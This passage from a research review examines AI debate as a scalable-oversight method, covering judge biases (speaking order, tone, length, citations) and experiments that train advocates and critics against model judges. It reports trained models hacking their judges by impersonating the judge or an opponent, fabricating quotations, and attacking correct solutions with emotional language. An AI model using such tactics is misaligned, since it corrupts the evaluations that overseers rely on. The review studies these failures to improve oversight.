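Judges who spotted the manipulated side were no more accurate than the others, at 52% against 51%. A judge who discounts a device will also discount it when the true side uses it, and will get some verdicts wrong as a result. The truth had so little influence in these debates that even a perfect correction would have left accuracy close to 50%. Self-reported familiarity with the device made no difference to how often judges followed it. Judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

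### Speaking first and speaking last

The order of speakers seemed to matter more than any device. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won 63% of the verdicts when it accused the culprit and 59% when it accused an innocent person. In the plain debates, judges were right 75% of the time when the true side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second.

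Liu and colleagues consider this comparison free of confounding because the true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. But each story kept the same order in all 17 versions, so the design can't rule out that the two stories in which the true side spoke second were harder for people. The model judges did better on those two stories in the plain debates, choosing the culprit in 8 of 12 verdicts, compared with 5 of 12 on the others. However, models may have their own order biases. Running each story in both orders would separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the story.

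With model judges this is easy, since a model can read the same pair of texts in both orders without remembering the first reading. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had models compare two answers to a question in each order. They counted a pair as inconsistent unless the second verdict favoured the same answer as the first, or both were ties. On a sample of 1,120 pairs, three small models were inconsistent at very different rates:

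- Llama3-8B on 76.2% of pairs
- Qwen3-4B on 44.4%
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%

Larger models also had trouble when the answers were of similar quality. On a harder set, where one model wrote all six answers to each question, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the best of the 13 general-purpose models tested, but were still inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases. People who compared answers to complex questions were inconsistent about a third of the time. The measure includes random variation, so order does not explain all of the inconsistency. Feng and colleagues also tested answers rather than advocates, but a debate between two skilled advocates probably resembles their harder set, since both cases would be well written and similar in quality.

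Model judges differ in whether they favour the first or second argument. The small open models that judged debates in the 2026 experiments on prior belief leaned towards the argument that appeared first. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the advocates took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the 290 verdicts in five of the six pairings of models.

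That advantage may come more from the chance to reply than from position itself, because the second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and nobody could answer the second speaker's last one. It is reasonable for a judge to give weight to an unanswered objection, even if the rules produced the advantage. The questions were moral and political dilemmas without correct answers, so the experiment could not show how much the advantage reduces accuracy.

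Extending the toy model shows roughly how much accuracy the judge loses to an order effect. Suppose the advocates are equally skilled, the pull of truth is $t$, and speaking first adds $c$ to an advocate's log-odds of winning. The judge is right with probability $\sigma(t + c)$ when the true side speaks first and $\sigma(t - c)$ when it speaks second. With $t = 1$ and $c = 1$, these are 88% and 50%, which average 69%. Without the order effect, the judge would be right 73% of the time. Randomly assigning the speaking order makes the contest fair to the advocates but does not recover those four percentage points of accuracy.

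A judge who reads both orders and averages the two log-odds does recover them, because

$$\frac{(t + c) + (t - c)}{2} = t$$

Experimenters can swap the order of the speeches in a transcript only if the speeches still make sense afterwards. They do in debates with simultaneous speeches, as in the main experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. When the second advocate replies to the first, the advocates have to argue the question again in the opposite order.

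### A confident falsehood against a plain truth

Tone can also favour one side. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) set a neutral explanation of a true answer against a forceful, emotional defence of a false one. Their questions came from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, such as the belief that sharks cannot get cancer. The same model wrote both answers and then judged them in random order, with no rebuttals. The researchers repeated this with five small open models.

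They counted how often the judge chose the false answer and also computed a version that gives more weight to confident errors. If $c_i$ is the judge's confidence on question $i$, the weighted rate is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{errors}} c_i}{\sum_{\text{all } i} c_i}$$

Suppose a judge gets three of ten questions wrong, with confidence 0.9 on each error and 0.6 on each correct verdict. The plain error rate is 30%, but the error rate weighted by confidence is $2.7 / 6.9 = 39\%$. If the judge were less confident when wrong than when right, the weighted rate would be lower than the plain one.

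The judge models repeatedly chose false answers, often with high confidence. Phi-4's stated confidence was fairly high even when it was wrong. Most of the models had higher weighted rates of choosing false answers on ordinary questions than on questions written to be tricky, which is a reason to include ordinary questions in such tests.

The experiment cannot show how much of this was due to tone, because the forceful advocate was always wrong. One question gives "Real" as the start of a historic Spanish football club's name and asks for the rest, adding that the club wears white and black and helped found La Liga. The answer is Real Union, and the forceful advocate argues for Real Madrid. A small model might choose Real Madrid even without persuasion. If it chose the false answer 30% of the time when both sides wrote plainly and 45% when the false side wrote forcefully, tone would account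 for a third of its errors in the second case. Agarwal and Khanna did not test two plain advocates or have a forceful advocate defend the truth. The detective study gave each device to both sides, so a shift can be attributed to the device.

Agarwal and Khanna also varied the length limit from 30 to 300 words. Most of the models made confident errors least often at around 90 to 120 words. Above that range, errors rose again for one model, rose mildly for two others, and stayed fairly low for Phi-4. They suggest that very short answers leave out details the judge needs, while long ones give the persuasive side more room to persuade.

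Both sides had the same limit, so this did not test whether the longer argument wins. There is better evidence on that question for people than for models. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, people voted more often for longer arguments, although these were no more likely to be right. The detective study offers an example for models. In a story about a stolen necklace, two of the six models chose the culprit after the plain debate, and five did after her accuser's argument was made longer. As with the human judges, the extra reason in the longer version may have persuaded them, and the filter had selected for such changes.

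### What makes a web page convincing to a model

Advocates also try to win by citing better sources, but whether this works depends on the judge's ability to tell good sources from bad ones. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied this in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, using real web pages that disagreed. They generated yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, searched the web for both answers, and took the most relevant passage from each page. A model then read one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and gave an answer.

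A passage's win rate is the share of such contests in which the model's answer agreed with it. The researchers paired each passage with at least five opposing passages and showed each pair in both orders. Passages in the main set averaged about 365 words. The models did not see web addresses or publication dates, and the researchers told them to answer only from the text.

Wan and colleagues then had another model edit the passages that argued for "yes" and measured how the win rate changed. Some edits targeted style and credibility by adding information or scientific references, or by making the tone more objective or technical. Others tied the passage more closely to the question by repeating it or its key words, or by adding a sentence that made the passage's position obvious. For comparison, the researchers added a closing line thanking the reader.

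The relevance edits raised win rates substantially. Compared with the closing line, scientific references and a neutral tone had no benefit or a slightly negative effect. In the unedited passages, similarity between the passage and the question also predicted the win rate for every model except GPT-4, while readability and variety of vocabulary did not.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and ignore features that people use to judge credibility. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. The comparison with people comes from earlier research, since no people judged these passages. A model also wrote the added references, so a judge that ignored them was not necessarily wrong. And adding a sentence that makes a page's position obvious not only increases the page's relevance but also makes clear which answer it supports when a model must answer "yes" or "no".

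Relevance probably matters less in a debate than among web pages, because two advocates given the same question will both address it, while some web pages only mention it in passing. When relevance is equal, tone or vocabulary could have effects that were hard to see among web pages. The tests also used models from 2023, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. Most of the questions had no agreed answer, so a passage's win rate does not measure the accuracy of the verdicts.

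### Whether newer models weigh the source

A model that sees no names cannot prefer a good source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, supplied the names. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the birth date of a fictional person. No model could have learned the answer in training, and both versions were equally plausible. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer with no sources and again after attributing the tables to, for example, a government registry and a social media user. Their measure is the change

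$$P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

If the probability of the registry's answer rises from 50% to 70%, the preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any existing bias the model had toward that answer, and presenting the tables in both orders balances out position effects.

Every model preferred a table with a named source to one without. Most ranked governments first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles had only a slight effect.

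These models rank sources in a fairly sensible order. Schuster and colleagues' findings do not contradict those of Wan and colleagues, who tested references inside an anonymous text, not the name of its publisher. The models in Schuster and colleagues' newer study could judge a source only by its name. In a debate the advocate supplies that name, so unless somebody checks it, a preference for official sources rewards any advocate who claims to have one. The largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters, and the study included none of the most advanced models of 2026.

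Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor substitute for testing which ones it favours. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers significantly contradicted the models' behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. Wan and colleagues likewise found little connection between how convincing a model rated a passage and how often that passage won.

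Most of the models also chose one of the tables in most cases, although they had the option of saying that the question could not be answered. For several models the probability of this third option was below 3%, even though there is no reason to prefer either of two unattributed tables. A judge that always picks a winner will give some weight to framing whenever the evidence favours neither side.

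### Invented references

An advocate without a reputable source might fabricate one. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) crossed true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, using about 220,000 prompts and seven models. The models produced false statements more often when a claim came with a citation, whether real or fabricated, than when the same claim had none. The journal's prestige and the author's apparent nationality hardly mattered, so the presence of a citation seems to have mattered more than its quality.

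Fabricated citations raised the error rate most when they accompanied true claims, by 3 to 22 percentage points, so the harm is not limited to making models accept false claims. Legal claims were less affected than claims about general knowledge, science or medicine. Khurana and colleagues did not test verdicts between two advocates, who could point out each other's fabrications.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) comes closer to a contest, with a test that adds invented studies and scholarly vocabulary to a wrong answer and makes the right answer casual and hesitant. This harsh test is useful for finding a judge's weaknesses, but it has the same limitation as the experiment by Agarwal and Khanna, because a judge that changes its verdict may be responding to the false authority, the weakened right answer, or both.

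Measuring how far each piece of evidence moves the judge would help to separate such effects. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) sets out a way of doing this for scientific hypotheses. A model reads findings one at a time and gives the probability $p_k$ that the hypothesis is true after the $k$-th. The weight of that finding is

$$w_k = \operatorname{logit}(p_k) - \operatorname{logit}(p_{k-1})$$

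A finding that moves a model's belief from 50% to 73% has a weight of about 1, and so does one that moves it from 90% to 96%. This makes it possible to compare judges who start with different beliefs. If an invented study had the same weight as a real one, the judge would be responding only to the form of the citation.

Checking whether references exist is an obvious defence, but it introduces errors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports on a model judge that reviewed the decisions of an automatic citation checker. When the judge overruled the checker and accepted a citation as real, it was right 43 times out of 45. Its more typical mistake was to call a real citation fabricated, which in a debate would hurt an honest advocate with an obscure source. Of 20 citations that the checker accepted and the judge did not examine, only 12 were correctly classified. As with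 verified quotations, an advocate can also misrepresent a source that exists.

### How framing can outweigh sourcing

Persuasiveness wins over accuracy most directly when an appealing interpretation outweighs a more telling fact. In the detective story about the necklace, the decisive clue is the marks that the culprit's pointed heels leave in a carpet. The innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Both details are accurate. Of the judges who explained their verdicts on this story, 34 relied on physical evidence, and 29 of them were right. Of the other 16, 4 were right. One judge who sided against the colonel wrote that his pockets gave him a better opportunity than the marks in the carpet suggested the woman had.

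Across all four stories, people who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is a correlation, and 53 of the 56 people who cited it had judged one of the two easier stories. In the story about the quarterback, they were right less often than the others (63% against 76%). Citing physical evidence didn't protect people from the devices either. When one side was using a device, those who cited physical evidence chose that side 69% of the time. An advocate with the wrong answer may still have a physical clue to present, and can use the same devices to present it.

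Repetition can pass for corroboration. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating information from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. Suppose that a registry is right 75% of the time and a social media account 60%, and that they contradict each other. The odds behind the registry's answer are 3 to 1 and those behind the account's are 1.5 to 1, so the judge should believe the registry. If three independent accounts agree, their combined odds are

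$$1.5^3 \approx 3.4$$

and the judge should narrowly prefer them. If two of the accounts copied the third, the odds are still 1.5 to 1. A judge who counts copies as separate witnesses will get this wrong. In the warehouse case, the advocate who blames the heater could mention the night staff's complaints in every speech, and the file would still contain only two complaints. Schuster and colleagues reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2% with additional training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources.

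A careful study can also lose because it may answer a slightly different question from the one before the judge and state its result with qualifications. The edits by Wan and colleagues suggest that a weaker page with a plain "yes" near the top would have beaten such a study, at least with the models of that time. An honest advocate can reduce this disadvantage by explaining how the study bears on the question, which is a reason to prefer debate to search results alone.

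Finally, an advocate can offer more facts than anyone will check. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models discuss political issues with people. The models were more persuasive when they put more factual claims in their messages, but the training and prompting methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. People apparently responded to the number of claims in a message without being able to tell how many were true.

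Those conversations had no opponent to dispute a claim. A second advocate could have pointed out the false ones, but refuting a false figure stated in a few words may take a paragraph. Under equal length limits, an advocate who makes ten doubtful claims can leave the opponent with room to answer only two or three. The judge then has to decide whether the opponent left the other claims unanswered because they were true or because there was no space.

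## Experiments that make the advocates more persuasive

In the experiments on framing, researchers chose a rhetorical device and tested whether it swayed the judge. An advocate trained on verdicts can discover such devices, but it can also learn to find better evidence. Accuracy should rise or fall depending on which wins more verdicts. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by making language models better at winning and measuring how accuracy changes. They hid a text from the judge in the 2023 and 2024 experiments but hid nothing in the 2026 ones, which mostly tested whether the advocate's own answers became more accurate.

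### Selecting arguments and training on verdicts

The easiest way to make an advocate more persuasive is best-of-N selection, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The model writes N drafts, a scorer such as the judge rates each one, and only the highest-rated draft enters the debate.

An invented example shows how this can help at first and then do harm. Suppose that 49% of a model's solutions to a maths problem are right, and the judge rates each of them 0.9. Another 50% are wrong and get 0.5. The last 1% are wrong but contain a trick that earns 0.99. The selected draft is right if no draft contains the trick and at least one is right, which has probability

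$$0.99^N - 0.5^N$$

| Drafts, N | Average rating of the selected draft | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 49% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 90% |
| 16 | 0.91 | 85% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 37% |

The rating keeps rising while accuracy peaks and then collapses. Someone who sees only the ratings cannot tell when to stop.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make answers with above-average scores more likely. Because this is repeated over many questions, a trick that works on one can spread to others, and a behaviour too rare to appear in a hundred drafts can gradually become common.

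### Training the advocates and the judge together

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used reinforcement learning to train advocates on the QuALITY questions. The advocates were copies of a model based on Anthropic's Claude 2. Each wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents. The reward was the judge's log-odds for the advocate's answer. If the judge gave answer A an 80% probability, A's advocate received $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ and B's received $-1.4$.

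Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained the same way but shown no arguments stayed at about 67%, so the improvement did not come from learning to guess from the wording of the answers.

The advocates also became better at winning, but their skill had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy. The gain in accuracy seems to have come from training the judge, which requires the correct answers that debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

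### More persuasive advocates and more accurate verdicts

Khan and colleagues found the relationship that Radhakrishnan had looked for. They made 20 advocates from four language models without training them, by varying the number of drafts or by having a model criticise and revise a draft. A model that could not see the story stood in for the judge and selected the drafts. A tournament gave each advocate an Elo rating, and each then debated a copy of itself on 400 other questions.

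Debates between higher-rated advocates produced more accurate verdicts, because these advocates had a larger truth advantage. Consultancy showed the opposite trend, with more persuasive consultants making the judge less accurate. With GPT-4-Turbo choosing the best of 16 drafts, judges did as follows:

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
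| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The human judges' confidence was also informative. In debates without questions from the judge, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right. But they judged advocates of only this one strength, so the finding that accuracy rises with persuasiveness comes entirely from model judges.

That finding also doesn't separate persuasiveness from general ability. The choice of language model affected the ratings more than anything else, and a better model may just understand the story better. Accuracy still rose with the number of drafts when the model stayed the same, which is evidence that selection has a real effect. However, Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous among the strongest advocates.

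Part of the decline in accuracy under consultancy follows from how often the judge agreed with the consultant. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the judge sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which by itself limits accuracy to 60%.

Better quotation may explain much of the improvement in debate. Stronger advocates used more and longer verified quotes. The judge became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotes and left the arguments, but was more accurate with the quotes alone than with both. The earlier single-turn study with human judges had suggested the same. Selecting for persuasiveness may thus have raised accuracy by improving the evidence, even while the arguments around it helped the wrong side. Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where advocates can give the judge verified evidence.

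The researchers also had to limit the length of the advocates' arguments. GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, so an advocate could raise its rating by writing more. The researchers asked for about 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

### Self-play with a calibrated judge

Arnesen and colleagues tested whether the trend holds when the advocates learn from verdicts. They first had to improve the judge, because unmodified GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a consultant 72% of the time and gave probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, which makes a poor reward. Training it on human verdicts from earlier studies made it more accurate and better calibrated.

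The advocate was a version of Meta's Llama-3-8B that had first learned from transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates. At each of its turns it wrote two speeches for the same side, which earned rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ based on the judge's final confidence. The researchers then trained the model to prefer speech 1 with probability

$$\sigma\big(7(r_1 - r_2)\big)$$

For rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, this is 80%. Standard direct preference optimisation uses only which speech was better, so it treats a narrow win the same as a decisive one.

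| Change during training | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 31% → 67% | 36% → 50% |
| Judge accuracy | Up 4 points | No clear trend |
| Words quoted from the story | Up 96% | Down 70% |

The debate win rates are for matches against models from other stages of the same training, while the consultancy figures show how often the judge agreed with the consultant. Four percentage points is about 17 of the 433 test questions, but the published p-value is below one in a million, so it was presumably calculated from more than one verdict per question.

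By the end of training, 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The correlation between its win rates with this judge and with an untrained GPT-4o was only 0.51, compared with 0.98 for debaters. The consultant seems to have learned what appealed to one particular judge, while the debaters learned something that other judges also found convincing.

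The advocates probably learned to quote more, since reading rebuttals made little or no difference to the judge. These results are good evidence that competition rewards advocates for revealing information, but weaker evidence about what happens when the judge has all the information and must decide whether an argument is sound.

### Training against a judge without an opponent

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how training affects an advocate when there is no hidden information and no opponent. A small Qwen3 model answered school maths questions, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was trained to prefer those it had accepted. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's approval did not inflate, so the problem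 came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training method.

The same errors also misled other judges. After training, three judges from different model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. As jury theory predicts, a panel gives limited protection if its members share a weakness.

Zhou also showed how the size of the problem depends on the difficulty of the questions. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $g$ the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

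$$\text{approval rate} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)f - a\,g$$

The gap can never exceed $1-a$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy. It can reach 80 points for a model that is right 20% of the time, but only ten for one that is right 90% of the time. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. In a version of the experiment that allowed reasoning, the model was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap reached only about nine points. An experiment on questions that a model already answers well will therefore show little of this kind of judge hacking, whether or not the judge is sound.

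The term $a\,g$ describes the opposite error, in which the judge rejects a right answer. Zhou's model had no critic to encourage this. A critic that wins whenever the judge rejects an answer benefits from this error, and can benefit most when $a$ is high.

When Zhou only told a judge to recompute the solution, the judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers. A judge that had to commit to its own answer before using the model's answer accepted 1.2%. Committing first worked because the judge could solve the problems.

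### Adding a critic

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in work for the research group Arcadia Alignment, asked whether a critic prevents such failures and whether the critic must be good at winning. They used best-of-N selection for both solutions and critiques. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, a weaker model estimated the probability that the solution was right.

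Selecting the critiques ought to change which solution is best for the proposer. Suppose there are two solutions and three critiques of each:

| | Judge's ratings after the three critiques | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.3 |
| Solution B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |

A is the better choice against a critique picked at random, but B is better against the most damaging critique, because A has a weakness that appears in only one of the critiques.

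On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's rating alone made the proposer win more often but give correct solutions less often. Adding one critique, not picked from several, prevented the drop in accuracy. Choosing the strongest of ten critiques made almost no further difference on programming problems, grid puzzles or formal proofs. Letting the proposer rebut the critique raised accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Letting a lone proposer write the same amount of extra reasoning did not reproduce the gains on programming problems and puzzles, but it worked better than debate on proofs.

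If a fixed critic is enough, the contest between two improving advocates, the main idea behind debate, may be unnecessary. But the main results cover only 28 questions, and the estimates become noisier as the selection of critiques becomes stricter, so the researchers could not rule out a small benefit. To save money, they also gave the advocates no private reasoning. Critics often listed several false flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

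*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which used no training, likewise found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the rebuttals left macro-F1 almost unchanged.

Best-of-N selection also works on one question at a time, so it can select a trick the model already uses but cannot teach the model to use it on every question.

### Critics that learn to exploit the judge

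In 2026, a team trained both sides by reinforcement learning, and the critics learned such a trick. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters played both proposer and critic on competition maths problems, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. In the longest format, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied and the critic spoke last.

The proposer's solutions became more accurate. With the weak judge, debate produced better solutions than a single proposer did, though training on the true answers produced better ones still. But the judge's verdicts worsened sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it first said that the solution looked correct and attacked it only in the closing speech, when the proposer could no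 longer answer.

Accuracy could still rise because training compares a proposer's solutions with one another. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, most proposals fail, but the right ones still earn above-average rewards. This works only if the judge can still partly tell right solutions from wrong ones, and the critic's tactics were weakening that ability.

These results came from one random seed, and the team spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the single proposer. They show that a critic can learn to hack a judge, but they are weaker evidence of how much debate helps.

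### A stronger model and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a more capable model, in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used harder questions, similar to those in the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed throughout. The judge alone solved 67% of the questions held back from training. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

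The researchers compared three protocols:

- A single proposer wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether its final answer was right.
- A critic attacked the solution before the judge ruled.
- The proposer also replied to the critic before the verdict.

One model played both roles, learned from both, and could reason privately before each speech. Another run rewarded the proposer for matching the true answers, which gave an approximate upper limit.

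After training, developers would use only the proposer's first answer, so Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a false objection does harm only if it makes the proposer worse.

| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Judge, single proposer | 72.6% |
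| Judge, proposer and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the single proposer and the true answers:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

The two-point gain is small and rests on three runs with a single proposer and four with a critic. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak. They concede that this figure is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same question as independent.

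The decline after the peak matters more. With a single proposer, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy levelled off and stayed there. A developer without the true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that must be stopped at the peak is of little use. Some of this stability may reflect slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and devoted only half of each batch to the proposer. Training a single proposer equally slowly would show how much of the stability comes from the slower training.

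### Measuring judge hacking with a correlation

To see whether the judge was being fooled, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well its verdicts matched the truth. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which, like macro-F1, exposes a judge who approves nearly everything:

$$(h - f)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}$$

Here $h$ and $f$ are the shares of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, $a$ is the share of all solutions that are right, and $p$ is the judge's approval rate. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. These invented figures are for 1,000 solutions, of which 700 are right:

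| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Approval rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 630 of 700 | 90 of 300 | 72% | 0.61 |
| Hacked by the proposer | 690 of 700 | 270 of 300 | 96% | 0.20 |
| Hacked by the critic | 210 of 700 | 15 of 300 | 23% | 0.27 |

The correlation falls in both kinds of hacking, although the proposer's reward rises in one and falls in the other. The correlation can also fall without hacking, because a model's remaining mistakes may become subtler as it improves, and a judge can miss them.

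In the experiment, the correlation fell steadily with a single proposer and held up much longer with a critic. The transcripts suggest that exploitation caused most of the fall. The single proposer learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent. It did so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the proposer did not learn to impersonate anyone, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

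A model can learn such tricks on one question and easily apply them to others, a kind of learning that best-of-N selection doesn't capture. A model trained on true answers did much better on its training questions than on new ones, while a model trained on the judge's verdicts earned similar rewards on both. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are more similar across questions than mathematical skills are.

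### The word limit

In preliminary debate runs, the critic's speeches kept getting longer, the critic won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The judge favoured longer speeches, as GPT-4-Turbo had in the experiments of Khan and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalised critiques that exceeded the limit. All three limits kept training stable, although critics allowed 150 words became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The researchers think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default without some such restriction.

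The 150-word limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. It also does not prevent much of the bad behaviour. Trained critics pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but they also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters to insist that the solution had a catastrophic flaw.

The critic's instructions made no lasting difference. Some critics were told to assess solutions impartially and confirm correct ones, while others were told to make the strongest case against every solution. Both developed the same habits because they were trained with the same reward. Training with rewards also led a proposer to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers, and it reached a similar peak accuracy.

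### A weaker judge and an extra round

Letting the proposer reply to the critic did not help with the standard judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could rarely solve a problem alone. A single proposer hacked this weakened judge fastest, adding a critic slowed the decline, and adding a reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy under the weakened judge was almost the same as under the standard judge with only a critic.

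This is the study's best evidence that debate can make up for a judge's limitations, as it is meant to. But the speeches got worse. Critics invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and proposers answered with capital letters and accusations. The reply seems to have helped by sending the judge back to the mathematical details, and simply asking the judge to check them might have the same benefit.

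### Convincing a judge of the truth

To find out what limits an honest critic, Kenton and colleagues ran another experiment in which they froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time with the true answers. In one version, they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right solutions and refute wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

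A critic that can learn to recognise an error may still fail to convince the judge of it. The judge may be too inconsistent for the critic to learn what works, or too unlikely to change its initial verdict. Either problem would weaken the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell, at least with this judge. In ordinary debate training, the critic can also improve its win rate more easily by exploiting the judge's weaknesses to defeat correct solutions.

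### Why the 2026 results differ

The proposer's accuracy rose in both 2026 experiments that trained a critic, but the judge stayed reliable in only one. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how difficult the questions were. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of its problems and recognise correct solutions, and its developers had limited each speech and each stretch of private reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Kenton and colleagues believe the limit on reasoning artificially weakened the model. Their own model had more to learn in both roles.

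The formula from Zhou suggests that a critic has a stronger incentive to mislead the judge when the questions are easy. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, a critic that never misleads the judge can win at most 10% of debates, and nearly all further gains must come from attacking correct solutions. If the proposer is right 65% of the time, it can win up to 35% without misleading the judge.

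The strength of the judge and the limits on the critic probably matter too. When the Qwen3 team used a stronger judge, hacking developed more slowly. Kenton and colleagues' critics also dominated when they had no word limits, so the two experiments agree more closely than their main results suggest. Speaking last cannot be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main debates. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

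Studies also disagree about whether training the critic helps. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn alongside the proposer worked no better than having no critic, whereas Arcadia Alignment found that an unselected critique gave nearly all the benefit. Reinforcement learning gives a proposer time to find what a fixed critic overlooks, while best-of-N selection may stop before that happens. The tasks, models and judges also differed between the studies.

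### Why mathematics may flatter the method

A maths problem has a definite answer, and an objection to a solution often concerns one step that even a modest judge can check. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the judge could solve two thirds of the problems alone. Disputes about a research plan or a policy rarely have a definite answer or a single step to check, so the judge would have less protection against an advocate that merely sounds right. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study had already found that the benefits of debate in reading comprehension did not extend reliably to other tasks.

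The maths problems made debate harder in one respect. The judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning, and a solution with a flawed step can still reach the right number. Even after finding a flaw, the judge might have to work out the answer to be sure. A debate about whether an argument is valid would be closer to what the theory describes.

Known answers also helped the researchers design the protocol, because they could see that accuracy collapsed with long critiques and recovered with short ones. On questions without known answers, they could have seen from the win rates that the critic was dominating, but not whether a word limit had improved the proposer's answers. For such questions, Kenton and colleagues propose using a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, in place of the true answers. Zhou's results are a reason for caution, since a judge more than three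 times the size of the trained model accepted 57% of that model's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards.

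## Evidence on when a judge should overrule the advocates

In the training experiments, some judges approved wrong solutions, while others rejected correct ones because of a critic's harsh attacks. Distrusting every advocate does not prevent both errors, because the judge then has to rely on its own reasoning, which is often worse than theirs. The judge needs to know when its own knowledge or checking is good enough to overrule them.

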